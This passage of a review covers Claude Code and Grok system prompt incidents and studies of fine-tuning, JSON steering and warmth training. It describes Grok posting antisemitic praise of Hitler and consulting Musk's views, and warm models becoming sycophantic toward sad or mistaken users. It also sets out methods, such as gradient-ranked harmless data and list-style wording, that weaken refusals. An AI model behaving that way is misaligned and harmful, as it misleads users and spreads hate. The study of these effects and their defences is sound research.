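Removing lines one at a time can also miss harm that several lines do together. Anthropic wrote that the word limits had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, which it did not identify. If two lines both ask for short answers, for example, deleting either may change nothing because the other still has its effect, so both would look harmless. For a prompt of 169 lines, testing every line alone takes 169 rounds and testing every pair takes another 14,196, so someone has to guess which lines belong together and remove them as a group.

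The company also did not explain why a limit on prose would make code worse. A plausible reason is that a model rereads everything it has written, so the text it writes between tool calls also serves as working notes for the next step. Twenty-five words are enough to name a file and describe the fault in it, but hardly enough to weigh two explanations of a bug. In 2023, GPT-4's answers about prime numbers had likewise become shorter and, by Chen and colleagues' count, less accurate. Opus 4.7 can also reason in a separate thinking stage, which the limits did not mention, and this may be why the loss was small.

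### Two other faults in the same weeks

Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force (2026) | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Avoid waits so long that the screen seemed frozen | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Make old sessions quicker to resume | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
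| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Make Opus 4.7 less verbose | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because in its tests medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. It explained the new default inside the product, and when users objected, it added notices and made the effort selector more visible. Most users still stayed on medium, and Anthropic eventually made high effort the default again, with an even higher default for Opus 4.7.

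The second change was an accident. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The missing text also caused requests to miss the cache that makes repeated requests cheaper, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

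By Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes overlapped, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. The word limits arrived six days after the fix for the caching bug. They were hard to notice because users had already been reporting poor quality for six weeks, so a new complaint looked like more of the same. The limits also went live on the day of a model launch, so anyone who compared 15 April with 17 April on the newest model was comparing two models as well as two prompts. Anthropic added that each change had affected a different part of its traffic, which made the overall decline look broad but inconsistent. At first, the company could not tell the reports from the normal variation in user feedback.

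Users supplied much of the evidence. Anthropic credited those who had sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. One would expect both changes from lower effort and lost reasoning. Such logs can reveal a decline that a fixed test misses, but they do not isolate the cause when several things have changed.

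A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ claimed that the prompt still favoured brevity after the reversal. This claim and Anthropic's account could both be true, since the phrases the user objected to, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits that the company withdrew. The same user wrote a script to counter five bad habits and reported better output. InfoQ went too far in taking this as confirmation that the limits had been harmful, because the script acted on all five habits at once and the user blamed some of them partly on training.

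Anthropic's new rules for prompt edits address these failures fairly directly. The company must now run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it will continue to test the effect of removing individual lines. New tools make edits easier to review and audit. A change written for one model should apply only to that model. The word limits were prompted by Opus 4.7 but had also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If an edit might reduce intelligence, Anthropic will add a soak period (a stretch of limited use before wider release), more evaluations and a gradual rollout. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have. It did not promise to announce each prompt edit to users. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for this, arguing that published benchmark scores may belong to an older prompt.

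### Cutting the prompt by 80%

Three months later, Anthropic had removed most of the prompt for its strongest models. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that the prompt was 80% shorter for the newest models, while older models kept the full text. Shihipar explained that models of the Opus 4 generation had needed many examples, but that later ones did better without them because their own ideas were more varied than the examples.

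Lists of prohibitions had also become a problem. Shihipar said that a model gives great weight to a "do not" instruction and gets confused when the user later asks for the forbidden thing. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), he reported finding single requests in records of the company's own sessions in which one instruction called for documentation where appropriate and another prohibited comments. The instructions came from sources including the system prompt, stored instruction files and the user. Claude usually worked out what the person wanted, but it had to use reasoning to resolve the conflict.

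The rule on code comments shows the change in approach. In the old prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This rule was wrong for some users and some complicated code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to match the surrounding code, including how densely it is commented. A less capable model might follow this instruction badly, which is one reason Anthropic now keeps a different prompt for each model.

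Wu pointed out that the model receives an instruction in every case, though it may be right in only 90% of them. Her example was a rule that Claude must always verify changes to a user interface, which wastes time when somebody only wants a word corrected. The word limits from April have the same problem. The limit on final responses had an exception for tasks that needed more detail, but the limit of 25 words between tool calls had none.

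As evidence for short prompts, Anthropic reported no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after removing more than 80% of the text. That is a weaker claim than an improvement, and the company had also seen no regression before it shipped the word limits, although its tests are presumably broader now. Coding evaluations also measure little about safety behaviour. Some of the old constraints existed to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and one that happens once in ten thousand sessions will not show up in an average score.

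In guidance for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, OpenAI made the stronger claim that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs and cut total tokens by 41–66%. Those prompts also dropped repeated instructions and simplified tool descriptions, so the figures do not measure the effect of prohibitions alone. Neither company has published an ablation that isolates that effect.

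Wu did not claim full confidence in the team's tests. The team first tests whether Claude completes a coding task correctly, then adds tests for behaviour that annoys people, such as telling a user to go to bed or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. One person must also approve every edit to the system prompt.

### Grok's sixteen hours in July 2025

Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly, with access to the earlier posts in the thread. In June 2025, Musk accused it of repeating the views of the established media and promised a fix. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that on the evening of Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt that told it to assume subjective views in the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

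A second change came at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July. In a thread on X, reproduced at length on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, xAI said that an update to the software that feeds the chatbot had attached eleven lines of old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Most were innocuous, such as those to reply in the same language as the post, leave out links, and admit when guessing.

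The company ran ablations and blamed three of the lines. One was an instruction to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The last was to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Two of the three were under the heading "Formatting".

By the next day Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, and at one point it adopted a nickname containing his name. In some cases no one had asked for such content, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Within a day, a Turkish court had ordered a ban on Grok and Poland's digital minister planned to report it to the European Commission, according to PBS's *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler*.

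xAI's explanation of the mechanism is believable. The instruction to reflect a post's tone turned the thread into a style guide. If the thread was friendly, the reply would be friendly, and if it contained hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more. Since Grok's reply then became part of the thread, the next reply had a worse example to follow. The company said that the lines had led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. An instruction about tone thus altered the response type, because Grok joined in where it should have declined.

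Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but xAI did not switch Grok off on X until 3:13 pm, about sixteen hours after the update. Afterwards it deleted all the attached instructions, rebuilt the surrounding software, and replayed simulated versions of the threads that had led to the bad replies. It also added monitoring and new checks before release. Its earlier checks had included tests of Grok's specialised prompt against the kinds of people who use X. Those tests helped little here because the software later added the old lines to the prompt, so Grok received different text from what xAI had tested.

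### How much the old instructions explain

The attached lines may not have been the whole cause. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites a reply from 5 July, before either change to the prompt, in which Grok repeated an antisemitic trope about Hollywood. The lines that xAI added publicly on 6 July also encouraged the same kind of reply, and they were still in the prompt when the old set was added. A copy of an Ars Technica report, *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*, records that the permission for politically incorrect claims disappeared from the public prompt late on 8 July. Comparing Grok's posts before and after cannot separate the effects of the two sets of instructions, because both were withdrawn within hours and Grok was offline.

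Ablations could separate the effects of the individual lines, but xAI published no scores and did not say whether it had tested the public lines this way. A line can also be harmful only in combination with others. "Reflect the tone of the post" would probably have done little damage alongside a firm instruction to refuse hateful requests, and permission to offend matters less if the model is not copying the tone of the post. On 15 July xAI restored a prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers, so it evidently did not consider that permission the main cause.

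The company also described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reported that Musk first blamed a "system prompt regression", but he later seemed to disagree with the company. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quoted a 12 July post in which he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to find a balance through the system prompt, and that there was too much garbage in the foundation model. The two explanations are compatible, because a prompt can only draw out what training has put into the weights. With a different model, the same eleven lines might have produced responses that were rude but no worse.

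The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more systematic test of the prompts by The New York Times. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API with system prompts that xAI had used at earlier dates. One question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer for lack of neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, which differed by a few lines, it named the left.

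By 11 July, the prompts had shifted more than half of the answers to the right, but about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the newspaper's figures in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The test had only 41 questions, and a model's answer to any of them can vary between runs, but the comparison with the business version is still good evidence that much of the slant came from the prompt.

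### Quick to change, hard to predict

Anthropic and xAI each removed the offending text from their system prompts almost as soon as they had identified it, because editing a prompt requires no retraining. Most of the delay came from finding out what was wrong.

Speed also encourages patching. In mid-July, xAI discovered that Grok 4, its newest model, tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. It added an instruction not to do so, with a note that a fix to the model itself was on the way, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Grok 4 could also pick up the Hitler nickname from web pages about the scandal. Willison (2025) recorded the patch, an instruction to avoid searching when a question concerned Grok's own identity, to which xAI later had to add the words "even when asked". Each such line may be sensible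 when it is added, but a few dozen of them make a prompt that nobody fully understands, and some will remain after the model whose faults they were meant to correct has been replaced.

Old instructions caused trouble in both companies' products. A software update brought them back at xAI, while Anthropic kept lines written for weaker models until staff found that they were constraining stronger ones. Like other software, a prompt therefore needs a named owner, a record of why each line exists, and new tests whenever the model changes.

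### Publishing the prompt

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts because of an earlier incident. On 14 May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and Grok started to bring up a racial conspiracy theory about South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. The company then promised to post its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. At the time, xAI and Anthropic were the only two major AI companies that The Verge could find doing so, according to a copy of its report, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

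Publishing the prompt did help outsiders in July. Journalists read the 6 July lines soon after xAI posted them, others noticed when one disappeared, and the New York Times could rerun old versions of the prompt. Without the archive, the newspaper would have had to rely on whatever answers people had saved.

But the archive was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the archive by hand, and the old instructions had reached Grok through a different part of the software. Willison recommended adding each new prompt to the archive automatically when it goes into service. This would work only if the system copied the final text that the model receives, including anything other software adds. Outsiders would still have to trust the company that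 the copy was complete, or try to extract the prompt from the model and compare the two.

Outsiders also cannot tell from a published prompt's wording how it affects the model. If Anthropic had posted its word limits on 16 April, most readers would have thought them reasonable, as its own staff did after weeks of testing. Detecting the harm took many runs on a large set of coding tasks, with and without the line. Outsiders can make the same comparison if the company sells access to the same model and lets them supply their own prompt, but only until it retires the model.

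Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code, which can edit and delete a user's files. Willison told Wu that he still had to intercept Claude Code's network traffic to read its prompt, and that he would like Anthropic to publish it as documentation. Wu said she would write that down as a feature request.

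## Training and steering models toward lists and JSON

Two of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts were under the heading "Formatting", and the company could delete them in minutes. Developers can also build a format into the model itself, by fine-tuning it on examples or steering its activations, so that it writes lists or JSON without an instruction in every prompt. In experiments, mostly with small open-weight models, a model that has learned to write lists has often refused fewer requests than before, even though one would expect its refusals to stay the same.

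### Harmless training data that weakened refusals

The first warning came from a study that used training data with no particular format. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight Meta model with seven billion weights, on Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance.

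One pass of training on Alpaca raised the harmful-compliance rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly raised it slightly less. The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the increases. The rate generally rose more with a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, or with smaller batches, which base each adjustment on fewer examples.

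He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. One of their methods predicts how training on one example affects another. Fine-tuning reduces a loss ℓ, which is low when the model gives the example answer a high probability. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) describes how the loss on example z responds to small changes in the weights. If the model takes one small training step on z, the loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

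η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If z is a pancake recipe and z′ is a harmful answer, a large positive value means that training on the recipe also makes the harmful answer more probable.

He and colleagues computed this for the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening usually shows whether a model is refusing. They ranked each harmless example by its similarity to ten harmful answers, minus its similarity to refusals of the same ten requests. In a second method, they compared the model's activations at the end of each example. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it with 520 harmful requests.

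| 100 training examples | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% |
| Alpaca, lowest-ranked by gradient | 3.8% |
| Alpaca, chosen at random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, highest-ranked by gradient | 66.5% |
| Alpaca, closest to harmful examples by activations | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful answers | 65.8% |

A hundred well-chosen harmless examples did as much damage as a hundred harmful ones. Most of the highest-ranked examples were bullet-point answers or mathematics. Even mathematics examples chosen at random did more damage than random examples from general collections of instructions, so the list format cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps training on lists and mathematics gets the model to start with the content, whereas a refusal would start with an apology.

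The rates are a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning because He et al. trained on the 100 examples five times, with a high learning rate and small batches, which Qi et al. had found to be more damaging.

### Requests that mention a format

Harmful requests often contain words that have nothing to do with the harm. In the harmless request "Create a list to explain the role of analytics in marketing", the first four words ask for a format and the rest gives the task. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether such style wording affects refusals in unmodified models. They collected harmful requests from seven public test sets and had GPT-4o cut each one to its core, using only words from the original. This left 2,134 requests, each in two versions, with and without its style wording.

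Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the style wording was present. Compliance rose most in Mistral's models, while in the Llama and Gemma families it rose only slightly or fell. The effect did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date, so newer and larger models were not clearly safer in this respect.

However, removing the wording changes more than the style. "Write an article about office chairs" is a request, but "office chairs" is only a topic, and a model might respond with a general description or a clarifying question. Some of the extra compliance may therefore come from the wording specifying what to produce. In a more controlled test, Xiao and colleagues added six styles to 50 harmful requests that they had reduced by hand. Asking for a list raised the average harmful-compliance rate by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for a news story and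 28.7 for Shakespearean English.

A request for a list thus influences a typical model only weakly. The researchers suspected that training could strengthen this influence. They had found that models that attended more to the style wording, relative to the rest of the request, tended to be more affected by it (a rank correlation of 0.46). They also found that style phrases that had increased compliance shared more word pairs with the OLMo models' public training data than did phrases in requests that the models still refused.

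### Fine-tuning on lists and poems

To test this, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on versions of the same 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. One version kept the original, varied wording and another had no style wording. Others asked for a list or a poem, either at the start ("Write a poem to explain the role of analytics in marketing") or at the end ("by writing a poem"). GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that touched on safety. They then rewrote the 2,134 harmful requests in the same styles and sent them to each fine-tuned model.

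Every version made the model more compliant with harmful requests. Varied wording did the least damage overall, while the list versions did the most and also raised compliance with harmful requests in other styles. Compliance rose most sharply when the request matched the style of the training data. A model trained on poems became especially likely to comply with harmful requests for poems, and the same was true for lists. Going by the researchers' settings, training took only about 16 weight updates. Putting the style wording at the start or the end made little difference, but mixing in examples without style wording greatly reduced the damage.

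Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a learned association between list requests and harmless intent, which forms when every list request in training is harmless. To check whether the model was only responding to familiar words, they tested harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. Compliance with these still rose after list training. It rose much less for requests that shared only the opening word "Create" with the training data. The model had apparently linked compliance to the idea of a list more than to the phrase.

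Another explanation, compatible with theirs, is that fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of the answer. A model that has learned to begin its answers to list requests with "1." is less likely to begin them with "I'm sorry", and the rest of the answer follows from the opening. One of the defences that Xiao and colleagues tested limits how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens. It kept the harmful-compliance rate close to its original level in most cases, which supports this explanation, but the model also learned the new style less well.

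### Adding fifty safety examples

The researchers' defence, SafeStyle, adds a few harmful requests with refusals to the training data, written in the style the developer is teaching. For a model learning from 10,000 list requests, 50 such examples were enough. If the training data has many styles, GPT-4o extracts the style wording, the software samples ten common word pairs from it, and GPT-4o works some of these into the safety examples.

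Xiao and colleagues compared SafeStyle with five other defences on three models and six styles. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns show the percentage-point change in the harmful-compliance rate on requests in the style the model had learned. The last column shows how much fine-tuning improved the model's answers to harmless list requests, measured by the change in its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o.

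| Defence | Lists | Poems | Legal documents | Gain on harmless lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +56.7 | +8.6 |
| Ordinary safety examples | −3.2 | +16.6 | +9.6 | +7.8 |
| Safety examples paraphrased to resemble the training data | −2.2 | +22.4 | +8.6 | +8.4 |
| Safety system prompt, added only after training | +2.0 | +11.2 | +31.0 | +2.9 |
| Safety-related layers frozen | +15.5 | +25.3 | +31.8 | +4.1 |
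| Limited change to the first tokens | +0.5 | +0.6 | −6.5 | +2.9 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.6 | +7.0 |

Without a defence, training on lists raised harmful compliance by 28 points on Llama, 26.9 on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B and 7.5 on Gemma-3-12B. SafeStyle brought all three rates slightly below their original levels. It had the best safety score in nearly every combination of model and style, although a safety system prompt did better for Gemma when the style was code.

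For lists, though, matching the style of the safety examples added little. On Llama, ordinary safety examples lowered harmful compliance by 3.2 points and SafeStyle lowered it by 3.6. Matching mattered more for poems and legal documents, where ordinary examples left much of the damage. Results were similar to those for lists on Dolly, which has a natural mixture of styles. Harmful compliance there rose by 41.6 points without a defence, but fell by 3.7 with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. A developer with varied data would get most of the benefit from ordinary safety examples.

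A defence that trains a model to refuse could also make it refuse harmless requests. The comparisons with GPT-4o used ordinary harmless requests, so they would show if the model had begun to refuse those, but they would probably not show if it had begun to refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A developer who uses SafeStyle should test the model on such questions separately.

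### Building and adding a JSON vector

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models toward JSON to test whether activation steering, which doesn't change a model's weights, also leaves its refusals unchanged.

They built the vector from 400 pairs of harmless prompts. Within each pair, the only difference was an instruction about the format, as in "List 3 fruits" and "List 3 fruits in JSON format". For each prompt, they recorded the activations at one layer at the last token, just before the model would begin its answer. They subtracted the activations for the plain prompt from those for the JSON prompt and averaged the differences over all the pairs. The subject of each prompt largely cancels out, since fruit appears in both versions, and what remains is a direction associated with the request for JSON. They then scaled this vector to length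 1:

v = (1/N) Σ (x_i⁺ − x_i), u = v / ‖v‖

Here x_i and x_i⁺ are the activations for the plain and JSON versions of prompt i, N is the number of pairs, and ‖v‖ is the length of v.

When the model answers a new request, the software measures how far the current activations h already point in the JSON direction. This is a single number, ⟨h, u⟩. The software then adds as much of u as is needed to reach z̄, the average value for the prompts that did ask for JSON:

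h′ = h + (z̄ − ⟨h, u⟩) u

Suppose that z̄ is 7 and the activations for a plain request have a value of 2. The software adds 5u to bring the value to 7, and would add nothing if the value were already 7. The simplest form of steering, by contrast, always adds the same amount. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a request is harmful, so the software steers all requests toward JSON in the same way.

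For each model, the researchers chose the layer that gave the most valid JSON. They then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, without disguising them. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful and relevant to the request.

| Model | Valid JSON, before → after | Harmful compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% |
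| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63% → 69% | 2% → 20% |
| Gemma-7B | 69% → 81% | 3.25% → 15.5% |

On Llama-3, steering raised the rate of valid JSON by 6 percentage points and the rate of harmful compliance by 18. That gain doesn't justify the harm, since constrained decoding can enforce the format without changing the activations. For comparison, the researchers also steered the models with a vector meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which raised harmful compliance further, to between 16% and 38.5%. Both kinds of steering also made the models more vulnerable to deliberate attempts to get around refusals.

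Xiong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence about the cause. Steering changed the model's token probabilities most at the start of the answer, where the model begins to refuse or help. It also moved the activations for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones. Before steering, a linear test could separate the two kinds of request with high accuracy. Such a test computes a score ⟨w, h⟩, where h is the activation and w is the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding a multiple c of the JSON vector u changes the score by c⟨w, u⟩. If that change is toward the harmless side, the model will represent every harmful request as slightly more like a harmless one.

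In a two-dimensional plot of the activations at one late layer, 58.2% of the harmful requests moved to the harmless side after JSON steering. The researchers caution that such plots are only illustrative because they reduce thousands of dimensions to two.

It is less clear that JSON in particular causes the increase. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that steering in random directions can also weaken refusals, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Steering the same models with random vectors of the same size would show how much.

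The researchers also tried a remedy much like SafeStyle, though only for the compliance vector. They built a new vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. In a test on Llama-3, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests when steered with the new vector, 36% with the original vector, and 4% without steering. With the new vector, it still refused slightly fewer harmless requests than it did without steering. This result doesn't show whether the remedy would work as well for a JSON vector.

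### How far to trust the safety scores

Xiong and colleagues checked their results on a second set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, with two automatic judges. One judge classified 25% of unsteered Llama-3's responses as refusals, and the other classified 86%. JSON steering reduced refusals in all three models by both judges' counts, but by only 3 to 5 percentage points by the second judge's. JSON steering does seem to reduce refusals in these models, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the test.

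Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores for fine-tuned models also shift when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned models with one billion and seven billion weights on Alpaca and Dolly, and repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which control details such as the order of the training examples. After training on Dolly, the smaller model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Retesting the same model also changed the score, and in one case the model refused a request on one run and fulfilled it on another. A higher temperature made the smaller model more compliant on average but had no clear effect on the larger one.

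The 28-point rise that Xiao and colleagues measured after training Llama on lists is much larger than the nine-point difference between seeds. In the same experiment, SafeStyle and ordinary safety examples differed by only 0.4 points, which is too little to rank the two defences, even if Llama-3.1-8B varies less than a model with one billion weights. The broad finding is better supported, because Xiao and colleagues repeated their first fine-tuning experiments three times, saw the same pattern with news stories and legal documents, and got similar results from other judges.

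Fraser and colleagues also found indirect evidence of why fine-tuning raises harmful compliance. They had the smaller model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. This raised harmful compliance far less than training on the original answers, so the cause seems to be something in the data that is new to the model rather than fine-tuning itself. That could be an unfamiliar format, but it could also be new content. Researchers who trained models to sound warmer found their refusals intact, so fine-tuning for a new manner does not always weaken refusals.

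Training on a strict format can also make a model seem less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. For the version of Qwen3-4B that did best on those questions, the share of answers that an automatic judge labelled harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When the researchers read such answers, they found that models trained on this task often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. The judge had labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. The apparent loss of safety was partly due to the models losing the ability to write a normal answer.

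The researchers propose reading safety scores alongside measures of capability. A developer would first decide what the model should be good at, choose the training settings and final version by accuracy on that task, and then test that version's safety. The researchers also recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model. If perplexity is high, the answers may be nonsense, and somebody should read them before trusting the judge.

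The same comparison can show when a defence works mainly by undoing the training. SafeLoRA pulls changes to the weights back toward the directions that safety training had used. On school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%, and 6.9% of the tuned model's answers to safety questions were judged harmful. The safest version of SafeLoRA lowered the harmful share to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. Another version kept nearly all of the accuracy and had a harmful share of 3.2%. Choosing between them by safety score alone would have lost most of the benefit of training.

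The length of training also matters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the data and then became rarer. For both models with eight billion weights, the final rate was comparable to the original one. Accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a developer would probably deploy that version. Qi and colleagues measured most of their models after one pass, and Xiao and colleagues' list and poem experiments stopped after two, so both may have tested the models when harmful answers were close to their most frequent. But Fraser and colleagues trained for five passes and saw no recovery. The choice of test can also reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

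Most of this evidence comes from models that fit on one or a few graphics cards. The largest open-weight model in the fine-tuning experiments had 13 billion weights, and the three in the JSON steering experiment were already old when Xiong and colleagues published their results. The findings are most useful to developers who adapt small open-weight models for products, since these developers may have no other safeguard. They can include refusals in the training data, send the finished model harmful requests in the format it has learned, and read a sample of the answers.

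Results may differ on commercial services. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface and found that it became safer on average, although some of its answers to requests for hate speech were more toxic than before. According to its log, OpenAI tested the new model against its usage policies before allowing anyone to use it, and may have added other protections that customers cannot see. Providers presumably take similar care with their own models. But OpenAI did not say how it reduced bullet points in GPT-5.5 Instant, so outsiders cannot tell whether that change carried any of the risks found in the small models.

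## Training models to sound warmer

A developer who wants a warmer model first has to decide what warmth is. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher define it as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They trained five models to sound warmer and found that the models then gave more wrong answers, especially to users who were sad or mistaken. The study appeared in Nature in April 2026, and by October other researchers had disputed its explanation of the result.

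### Rewriting 3,667 answers

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They selected 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 responses, balanced across factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and a catch-all category. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each response in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They compared 50 rewrites with the originals, then used the full set for supervised fine-tuning of Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

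The preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes the rewriting prompt. GPT-4o had to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and use "we".

To check that training had worked, the researchers used an existing score called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, a small and old language model, to compare how probable a response r is after two different openings:

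W(r) = log p(r | "My friend said") − log p(r | "The stranger said")

A response that is equally probable after both openings scores zero, and one that sounds more like a friend scores above zero. The full measure also uses lover, mentor and idol on the warm side, and enemy, examiner and dictator on the cold side. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals. Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs (complete passes through the training data) and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after the second epoch. Longer training might also have caused other damage.

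The test questions came from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Disinfo (conspiracy theories) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative). The models answered in ordinary prose, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Each question had 18 versions. Some added a sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the model or what was at stake, and half of the versions included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

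### Average losses and the "10 to 30 points"

On the unmodified questions, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and question sets. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model, and 11 when the user stated a false belief.

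That last figure is not a measure of sycophancy alone, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user stated no belief. In the preprint's regression, the gap between warm and original models was 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one. The extra sycophancy is the difference between the two gaps:

(warm − original, with false belief) − (warm − original, without) = 11.0 − 7.6 = 3.4 points

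The study's abstract gives a larger increase in error rates, 10 to 30 points. The University of Oxford's press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) lists the same range as a key finding. The preprint's results for each model, averaged over the four question sets, help explain this range.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Sad and false belief |
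|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | +0.3 | +13.0 | +5.2 | +15.1 |
| Llama-70b | +4.8 | +11.5 | +4.5 | +10.2 |
| GPT-4o | +4.1 | +2.3 | +6.8 | +6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | +15.1 | +9.2 | +13.4 | +13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | +9.7 | +20.8 | +13.2 | +27.5 |

*Increase in error rate after warmth training, in percentage points.*

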